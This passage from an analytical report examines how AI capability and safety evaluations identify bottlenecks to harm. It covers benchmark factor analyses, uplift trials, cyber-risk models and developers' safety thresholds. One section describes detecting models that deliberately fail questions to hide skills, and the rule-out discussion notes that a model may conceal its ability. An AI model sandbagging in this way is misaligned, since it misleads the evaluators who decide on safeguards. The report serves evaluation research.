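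Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor and a smaller factor for reading and knowledge. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.984, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95, but it slightly missed their chosen cut-off on a measure of error. They reached this fit after several other models had failed, and by allowing three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. Good fit is weaker evidence for a model when researchers have adjusted the model to the same data.

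More recent results are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) presents a test of basic mental skills and also analyzes 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. One general factor accounts for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variation in each. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many of them apparently measure the same thing.

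Burnell and colleagues seem to disagree, because their three factors had only modest correlations with each other (0.22 to 0.51) and together explained 82% of the variation. But the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70, as they expected from so few models. A different statistical method gave similar factors, which is somewhat reassuring, but it used the same 29 models. Two of those, closely related versions of one OpenAI model, scored more than three standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored much more than one above. Those two account for 78% of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor may largely describe whatever OpenAI did to them.

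Scores on different tests may also rise together simply because bigger models are better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, examined this with 4,395 downloadable models and 19 sets of puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis fitted well and produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Scores on this factor rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Kearns concluded that the factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

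Kearns then built an alternative in which size influences each ability directly and scores follow a logistic curve. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three sizeable ones that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The third, which appeared mainly in the largest models, loaded most heavily on puzzles that require tracking changes over several steps. This skill would be interesting to measure separately, since long tasks probably depend on it.

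The thesis contains evidence against Kearns's explanation that the improvement came from separating size from ability. Another version used the logistic curve with no information about size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same. Changing the scale of the scores was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. This is worrying for anyone trying to discover how many skills models have, because the answer depended on how the percentage scores were expressed.

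The new method didn't clearly predict better either. When Kearns hid one set of puzzles at a time and predicted the scores on it, the new method had a lower average error than a competing one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Factors in safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), whose senior researchers work at AISI, is the largest psychometric study of AI safety tests so far. It covers 192 models and eight benchmarks, and its factor analysis uses 134 of those models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.97. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

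One general factor clearly isn't enough here. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Scores on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful had a strong negative correlation with scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests. A model could therefore improve its average safety score by refusing more of everything.

The evidence for the contextual harm factor is weaker because it rests on only two benchmarks, one of harmful requests and one about health. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching answers for particular phrases, while the others use trained classifiers, language models or similar tools. Scores on the two may correlate partly because of this shared scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether there are two factors or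 three.

These factors describe how models respond to harmful requests, not what dangerous capabilities the models have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites one benchmark on which models' refusals poorly predicted how risky their biological outputs were.

There appears to be no published factor analysis of a suite of dangerous-capability tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the closest work, a set of joint cybersecurity tests by government bodies in Britain, the European Union and Australia. The testers used a statistical model to estimate how different settings changed the success rates of two AI models. Two models are far too few for a factor analysis, because any two tests will correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively, unless the models tie on one of them. It is therefore unknown whether skills such as evading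 detection and exploiting vulnerabilities form separate factors.

Item response theory could still help with such tests by detecting models that hide what they can do. A model that deliberately fails one type of question would seem to lack that skill, and evaluators might name the wrong bottleneck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious during a safety test, either throughout or only on some questions. They then looked for answers that were improbable given each model's estimated ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the method detected at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on some questions, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. Because these models were prompted to be cautious, it is unclear how well the method would detect a model that had learned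 to conceal a dangerous skill.

### Knowledge and reasoning in AI scientists

The closest published attempt to connect separate skills with success on whole tasks concerns harmless scientific work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, including molecular simulation and working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, passes its instructions to tools and returns the results.

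Experts wrote two sets of questions for each domain, one about the facts that the tasks require and one about the kinds of inference they require. Ríos-García and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to each set separately, which gave each model a knowledge ability and a reasoning ability in each domain. They then used these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the detail of the tool descriptions to predict how often the agents would complete the tasks.

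Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the best formula explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. That is how the results section reports the 41.4%, but the paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that it is due to the underlying AI model as a whole. The results section's version would matter for locating a bottleneck, because it suggests that an evaluator could learn more about an agent's prospects by testing its reasoning than by testing its knowledge.

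That conclusion rests on only three models. For each combination of domain and breadth, the best of the eight formulas compared has three adjustable numbers, which are a baseline, a weight for knowledge and a weight for reasoning. With as many adjustable numbers as models, the main obstacle to a near-perfect fit is a set of assumptions that keeps the weights from straying too far from the average. If the models also differ in some other way, such as how reliably they use tools, that difference can easily show up in the formula as a difference in knowledge or reasoning.

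All eight formulas are also compensatory, meaning that a model with no knowledge of a domain could in principle make up for it with enough reasoning. They add knowledge and reasoning together before applying the logistic curve, and the weights for a given task are the same for every model. None of the eight could represent a case where lack of knowledge is an absolute barrier for one model and poor reasoning is an absolute barrier for another.

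The scaffold result illustrates how an average can hide a bottleneck. On a surface-modeling task, GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded with one scaffold and always succeeded with the other, and on a machine learning task its success rates were 0% and 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always succeeded at the surface task with both scaffolds. For GPT-OSS-120B on these tasks, the scaffold, or the model's ability to work with it, clearly limited success. But the formula gives each scaffold a single effect shared by all models, so this large effect on one model contributes to an overall figure of 1.5%. The evidence for the bottleneck comes from changing only the scaffold, as in a task ablation.

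Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt and let them continue. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. Agents identifying unknown substances or planning chemical syntheses improved only when they received nearly the whole attempt, probably because their difficulties recurred throughout the task. This fits the idea that reasoning was the weak point, but a nearly complete attempt supplies knowledge as well as reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

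### Why a factor need not be a cause

In a group of children aged six to sixteen, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all correlate because all three increase with age. A factor analysis would produce a strong general factor, but making a child taller would not improve their arithmetic. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be larger, with more and better training data and more practice at following instructions, so most of their scores rise together.

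Researchers can adjust for some of these influences. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation between sets of puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation might reflect a real shared ability or the training data, which Kearns did not measure. Burnell and colleagues found signs that training methods shape the factors too. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor. Some of the separation between the two factors may therefore come from differences in how developers trained the models, and it could disappear once every model receives the same kind of training.

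The format of a test can also produce patterns that look like skills. Luo and colleagues mapped 5,761 questions so that those favouring the same models lay close together. A set of puzzles about following directions split into two clusters, one containing all the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and the other all those whose answer was "no". Some models apparently did better on one answer than the other, whatever the puzzle. When the researchers excluded this effect, two models that differed by only 14 correct answers overall moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly warns that simple statistical features are enough to solve some biology tests, so the same test may measure biological skill in one model and pattern matching in another.

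Small samples make these problems worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 questions from one benchmark that discriminated best in the first half, and checked them in the second. Without a statistical correction, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. The correction raised this to 68%. The study had far more models than anyone is likely to test on an expensive cyber range. Adding near-copies of existing models increases the count but adds little information, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of the models they started with.

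A strong general factor also makes it hard to find out whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a task uses two skills and every model is equally good at both. If success requires both skills, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 will succeed 25%, 53% and 78% of the time. A compensatory formula with suitable weights gives 25%, 52% and 79%, and no realistic amount of data would distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires models that are strong at one skill and weak at the other, which are rare when one factor accounts for most of the variation. Hofmann and colleagues tried estimating several abilities at once and got worse results than with a single ability for each benchmark.

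Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, and this is its most serious problem for finding bottlenecks. If every model fails at the same step, their scores on that step do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything, and no factor will represent the missing skill. Analysts often delete questions that every model passes or every model fails before they begin. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did so because these questions contain no information about how the models differ, which was sensible for their purpose. In a study of dangerous capabilities, however, the deleted questions could include the one step that keeps every model from completing the task.

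## From the limiting step in a test to the limit on real-world harm

A test can correctly identify its own limiting step and still be a poor guide to what limits real-world harm. Suppose 100 people in a town try to mend a clock each year and seven succeed. A chatbot that doubled their success rate would double the number of mended clocks. A chatbot that persuaded another 100 people to try, without teaching anyone anything, would have the same effect. The tests described so far mostly measure the success rate and provide little information about how many people would try, how often, or how much damage each success would do.

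### What tests leave out and what they add

The organisers of an uplift trial give participants a goal, a workplace, materials and permission to do the work. A malicious actor has to want the harm and avoid detection for as long as the work takes. AISI's cyber ranges have no human team that watches for intruders and responds. CSIS says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

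Many tests also cover only steps that come well before the harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. This is evidence that the model helps non-experts write protocols, but not that it helps them produce anything from those protocols.

A model's help with the tested steps can matter even when other obstacles keep the overall success rate low. Suppose the tested steps succeed 10% of the time, and obstacles outside the test independently stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The overall success rate is 0.1%. If a model raises the success rate on the tested steps to 20%, the overall rate doubles to 0.2%. The outside obstacles still keep the total low, but they would cancel the model's effect entirely only if they stopped every attempt.

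The risk of being caught works differently, because it limits retries. Ten independent tries at fitting a clock part, each with a 10% chance, succeed about 65% of the time. If the owner has a one-in-five chance of taking the clock away after each failure, the figure falls to 34%. Doubling the chance per try to 20% multiplies the overall chance of success by about 1.4 without that risk and by 1.6 with it. A test that allows retries without risk can therefore understate how much a more reliable model would help someone who might be caught after a failure.

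Tests also add obstacles. The Active Site trial gave novices eight weeks, paid them by the hour and barred them from asking questions on online forums. Some real actors would have more time, more training or a stronger motive. A cap on computing can also stop an AI agent before it reaches the limit of its ability. These restrictions make test results understate what could be done in the real world, while the real-world obstacles that tests leave out make the results overstate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

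### Who is trying

CSIS pictures a harmful outcome as a gate that an actor reaches by ladder. The rungs are things like expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. Each actor already has some rungs, and a model can add others. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because a model can explain the physics to anyone but cannot supply material or facilities. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by Allison and Herzog, who argue that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states that already have the scientists and the industry. An explanation could therefore be valuable to such a state even if it is useless to an individual.

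If success requires both knowledge and facilities, giving knowledge to somebody who cannot get facilities brings them no closer to it. The ladder is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that every added rung helps.

Most uplift trials in biology have nevertheless recruited novices. Critics argue that help for trained people matters more and comes sooner. Trained people know what to ask and can recognise bad advice, so they can benefit from a model that would only confuse a beginner. They may also lack just one or two skills, and by Kremer's arithmetic, fixing one weak step is worth most when the others are strong. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed would get its warning late. Past cases give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher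 probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States.

The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that for every trained person who wants to cause some harm, there are 1,000 novices who do. If a model raises the trained person's chance of success from 10% to 30%, it adds 0.2 expected successes. If it raises each novice's chance from zero to 0.01%, the thousand novices add only 0.1. If it raises their chance to 0.1%, they add 1, five times as much as the trained person.

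A trial with 77 novices would very probably record no successes in either case, so uplift trials of this size cannot settle the dispute. Historical cases cannot settle it either, because past attackers may have had training only in the sense that nobody else got far enough to be noticed, and a better model might change that. The two groups might also differ in how much damage each success would do.

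Even so, the lack of trials with trained people is a serious gap. Trained people differ from each other much more than novices do, so it is hard to form two comparable groups. Researchers could instead give each person two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. This compares people with themselves, although those who use the model first may learn something from it that helps them on the second task.

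### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the whole path from attackers to harm. It writes the expected harm from one kind of attack as

$$\text{harm per year} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a success. $P$ is itself a product of step-by-step success rates. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, SaferAI estimates frequency, success and harm separately because AI can affect them in different ways.

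*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this to nine scenarios, from an amateur's email fraud to espionage by a leading state's best unit. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand payment. SaferAI estimates that without AI, 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

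Doubling any of the four numbers would double the damage. Capability tests relate most directly to $P$, so they could easily miss a model that lets each group attack twice as many firms without changing $P$.

SaferAI checked the scale of these figures against ransom payments. If everyone in the trade earned as much as the scenario implies, worldwide payments would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that one analytics company counted for 2024. This gives mild support to the product of the factors but not to each factor separately, because twice as many groups with half the success rate would yield the same income while leaving twice as much room for AI to improve $P$.

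#### Where the estimates came from

SaferAI estimated the no-AI figures from industry and government data, and one expert reviewed each scenario. It used more people to estimate the effect of AI. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI had asked experts about one step of a six-step scenario. For the full version, it approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

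In the Delphi process described earlier, each of the nine participants had to make 50 estimates for the small-firm scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

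The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. When SaferAI compared the language model's estimates with the human ones, the model's success rates were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the increase in total risk based on human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the language model's. The human estimates also implied a small chance of losses so large that the average was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

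For the small-firm scenario, SaferAI published ranges based on the language model's estimates. Each cell below gives the most likely value, followed by the range that contains the middle 90% of simulated outcomes.

| Factor | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
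| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

Better AI raises the most likely number of groups by about half, but the range within each column spans more than a factor of ten. The uncertainty about the number of attackers is therefore much larger than the estimated effect of better AI on that number. The human ranges were generally even wider. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which also converts capability tests into risk estimates, warns that all its figures are highly uncertain.

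#### What the models imply about bottlenecks

None of the four factors was the largest contributor to the increase in risk in all nine scenarios. Attempts per attacker was never the largest, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attempts would raise the risk of detection. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The amateur fraud scenario had the largest increase with late-2025 AI, while the estimated risk from top-level espionage fell. SaferAI attributes the fall partly to the language model giving narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, so the fall is poor evidence that AI hinders espionage.

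For the small-firm scenario, SaferAI used the human estimates to rank the steps by how much each contributes to failure. It compared the logarithms of the success rates, because the rates multiply and their logarithms add. For the clock repairer's rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the three steps would account for about 4%, 8% and 88% of the difficulty. Without AI, gaining higher-level permissions was a bigger obstacle to attackers than spreading to other machines. With late-2025 AI, that order reversed, because the experts expected AI to help mainly with permissions. A defender who relied on the older ranking would have misjudged where attackers were most likely to fail.

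The formula treats its factors as independent, and a commenter on SaferAI's summary objected that they are not. If an attack becomes more profitable, more people will attempt it, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more on stopping it. Suppose AI doubles the success rate and the extra profit then attracts twice as many groups. The damage would quadruple, while the formula with $N$ held fixed predicts only a doubling. Or defenders might cut the success rate back to where it was, and the damage would not change.

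The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, so that the experts can take such reactions into account. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario if the question is broad. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about how the parts combine, and that their disagreement doesn't show when the organisers choose the formula.

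Each side has a point about a different use of the breakdown. Finding a bottleneck requires some breakdown, because nobody can find one from a single figure for total damage. But the product deserves little trust as a forecast of the total until somebody tests it. SaferAI concedes that its fixed picture of attackers and defenders is probably the biggest drawback. It also says it has not yet validated the scenarios against real incidents, and it advises against using the figures directly for decisions.

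### What real attacks suggest

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let them operate on a larger scale. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

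If these attackers had mainly been held back by a lack of skill, we would expect AI to enable kinds of attack that they could not manage before. An increase in the same kinds of attack suggests that they had been short of time, labour or money instead. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* had similarly forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The annual review in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects changes in attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than in their goals.

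The report is harder to reconcile with SaferAI's finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of extra risk. The two are compatible if the rise came mostly from new attackers, because SaferAI counts those separately. Incident reports seldom show whether attacks came from new attackers or from existing ones making more attempts, because victims see only the attack. When AI enables a beginner to carry out a familiar attack, it adds to the volume of attacks by removing a skill bottleneck, even though the method isn't new.

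There are other reasons not to conclude that skill no longer matters. Agencies learn only about attacks that someone notices, and the most skilful attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed. More attacks may not cause proportionally more damage, particularly if most of them fail. Software can also repeat cyberattacks unusually easily, whereas every attempt at laboratory work uses up materials and weeks of someone's time. Evidence that volume limits the harm from cyberattacks is therefore little evidence that it limits the harm from laboratory work.

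The situation is also changing within weeks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), this followed the news that two models had solved the Zero Energy range. November's "not novel" assessment describes what attackers were doing with the models they had, and they may act differently with stronger ones.

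### Skill or spending?

Skill is also hard to separate from volume on the defenders' side. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding software flaws from building working attacks that exploit them. It concludes that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in building attacks. On an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

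Among 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious flaws recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had launched a programme with up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

Epoch AI points to the software library curl, which earlier AI tools had searched heavily for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went beyond the earlier tools. This supports the spending explanation, though such well-checked code may also have had few flaws left for any model to find.

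Skill and volume overlap. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Reviewers then spend less time on each result, so the same staff can handle more results. An improvement in one component skill would therefore appear in the records as a rise in volume. Running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code, with the same budget and number of reviewers, would show how much of the increase came from the model.

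## Whether safety thresholds should track components or end-to-end success

AI developers usually word their capability thresholds as outcomes, such as a novice building a weapon with a model's help. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, they rely heavily on tests of component skills. They then have to argue from the test scores to the outcome, and that argument can be wrong even when every score is accurate.

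### How the frameworks word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. This threshold describes an end-to-end outcome for a person using the model.

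The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is based on a component: the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for that expertise. But the policy defines substitution by the model's effect on the whole task, which is that a well-resourced team could use the model to finish work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world where the best AI models date from 2023. Without that fixed date, a model could stay below the threshold because a rival's model already offered the same help.

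Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That leaves room for late disagreements, which Gekker and colleagues wanted developers to settle while designing the test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. In OpenAI's summary, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model reaches the High level for cyberattacks if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, which is end-to-end success, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which is a component. For evidence, OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies and slower "deep dives" to check them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that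 the framework does not discuss the details of these tests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. When the company tested Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, a model would reach the level for cyberattacks if it helped attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. No capability test can measure this directly, because expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage they do. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost perfectly on single-skill challenges but failed every simulated end-to-end attack. From this evidence, Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the level.

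The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets companies that sign it set their own thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. Companies must define the tiers by model capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The code accepts many kinds of evidence, from question sets to simulations and human uplift studies, so a company can comply by setting thresholds for either components or end-to-end success.

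### The decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's September 2026 decisions about the novel-weapons threshold show how a developer uses component results to reach a verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons and concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace that talent.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The results differed only modestly, and the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier one. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

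The comparison saves work, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. Citing several weaknesses makes the verdict more reliable, because only one has to be a real barrier. If there were three, each with an independent 70% chance of being something a team could not work around, the chance that at least one was a real barrier would be about 97%. The chances are probably correlated, though, because the same experts chose the tests and the same elicitation methods produced the scores.

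A wrong verdict would also matter less here because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Its policy for a model above the threshold is to extend its existing protections to more uses, so the company seems to have put much of the response in place early.

### The premises of a rule-out argument

Developers who conclude from a missing skill that a model falls short of a threshold are relying on four premises:

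1. Every workable route to the harm requires the skill.
2. The people in the threat model cannot get the skill from anyone or anything else.
3. The test would reveal the skill if the model had it.
4. The model does not have it.

If all four are true, giving those people the model will not enable them to complete the task.

The first premise fails if there is another route, as when the clock repairer installs a modern mechanism instead of fitting the old part. In May, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds. METR thought the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before it could fully automate it. Very fast progress therefore doesn't always require AI that can replace human researchers entirely.

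The second premise is false if a colleague, a hired specialist or another AI model can supply the skill. The model that failed the test might then help with everything else.

The third premise can fail if elicitation is weak, the model gets too little compute, or the model hides its ability. It can also fail if the test ends too soon, as did the runs on AISI's Cooling Tower range that stopped before the industrial steps.

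The fourth premise can fail through bad luck or because "does not have it" means "rarely succeeds". If a model fails a test 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts and recognise a success would get at least one 78% of the time.

The argument holds only if all four of its premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and the chances are independent, all four are true only 66% of the time. The model may still be safe when a premise is false, so the probability that it is safe could be higher than 66%. But a developer can feel fairly sure of each premise and still have much less reason to trust the argument as a whole.

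When a model passes the component test, the developer loses a reason for reassurance but still doesn't know whether the model can complete the whole task. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. This is a weaker conclusion than saying Astra had them. A developer that imposes safeguards on this basis will sometimes do so unnecessarily, but if it waits for proof, it will sometimes act too late.

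### Why track components

Component tests can detect progress that end-to-end tests miss. Suppose a task has four steps, and a new model succeeds at each of them 50% of the time, up from 30% for its predecessor. The success rate for the whole task rises from 0.8% to about 6%. In 20 attempts at the whole task, the old model would have an 85% chance of failing every time, and the new one would still have a 28% chance. Twenty attempts at each step would produce about 24 successes in total for the old model and 40 for the new one, which is a much clearer difference.

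Such a warning may come far too early. Models were beating experts on biology questions well before anyone had shown that they helped novices much in a laboratory. A developer that treated expert-level answers as the threshold might have restricted useful models for a year or more before the danger arrived. Such restrictions can block some harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges the filters on Fable 5.1 do. Frequent false alarms may also make people slower to respond to a real one.

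Components are also cheaper and safer to test. Nobody can directly test whether a novice could use a model to make a weapon, because a successful test would produce one. The safety advantage is smaller in cybersecurity, where evaluators can run a whole attack inside a simulated network. Developers can test every new version of a model on a set of questions for very little money. But once models score close to 100%, the questions can't measure further improvement, and developers need harder tests, which are often more like whole tasks and cost more.

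Knowing which component is dangerous also allows narrower safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders need to do, while its filters block other exchanges that carry more risk. A single score for whole attacks would not have helped Anthropic decide which exchanges to block. However, a narrow safeguard works only if people can't easily get the blocked help elsewhere, so it depends on the second premise of the rule-out argument.

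### Why track whole tasks

A threshold based on end-to-end success can be set without guessing the bottleneck. In the Active Site trial, much of the failure on the DNA assembly task was first attributed to bench work and then, after a recount, to planning. A threshold for help with bench skills would have rested on the mistaken first diagnosis. The recount did not change the number of completed assemblies, so a threshold based on that number would not have been affected.

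End-to-end tests also cover what happens between components, such as choosing the next step and recovering from mistakes. Irregular's short cyber tests, for instance, gave little indication of how large the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would be on AISI's Zero Energy range.

The same result shows the main weakness of waiting for end-to-end success. Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, and the next model tested got a perfect score. A developer watching only that score would have had no warning before it had a model with the full capability. Because the success rates of individual steps multiply, raising a model's success rate at each of 20 steps from 85% to 99% raises its chance of completing all 20 from 4% to 82%.

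An end-to-end test also depends on assumptions. Its designers have to choose the route, the starting point, the budget and the amount of help. If participants fail the simulated task, the developer can infer that the model is safe only by assuming that the real task is at least as hard for the people it is worried about. That assumption can be false if participants had less time or help than those people would have. A success can also mislead if the simulation leaves out defenders who would be present in reality.

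For these reasons, I would not expect either kind of test to replace the other.

### Early alarms and safety buffers

Developers can use easy-to-run component tests as an early warning and still base the safety threshold on end-to-end success. When a model scores above the warning level, the developer runs more realistic tests, prepares safeguards, or both. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives work roughly like this.

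*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gave an early account of tripwire capabilities, which are capabilities that should prompt a developer to have strong protections in place. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to correspond to a plausible threat model with very high potential damage, to require protections that are hard to build, and to be something AI might soon be able to do. Its description also had to help people design early warning tests. This last criterion links component and end-to-end thresholds, because a description of an outcome is much more useful if evaluators can work out which skills to watch for before AI can achieve it.

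The distance between the alarm and the threshold is the safety buffer. It has to cover the progress that could happen before the next test, plus the progress that could happen while the developer prepares its response:

$$\text{buffer} = g \times (t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{response}})$$

Here $g$ is the rate of progress, $t_{\text{test}}$ is the time between tests and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time needed to put safeguards in place. Suppose a model's score on a component test rises by 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take two months to build. The alarm should then be at least 20 points below the score that corresponds to the threshold. If the rate of progress doubles, the model gains 20 points in two and a half months, so it could pass both the alarm and the threshold between two tests.

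The formula needs a measure that rises fairly steadily, which is a good reason to set alarms on components, because end-to-end success can go from 4% to 82% while the component rates rise by only 14 points. The developer also needs to know which component score corresponds to the threshold, usually the least certain number. Better prompting or tools can also use up part of the buffer without any new training.

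Anthropic's first policy included a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

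In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly make a similar assumption. They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual from month to month, because AI may speed up the research itself. A buffer measured in research effort could therefore remain adequate even if one measured in months became too short.

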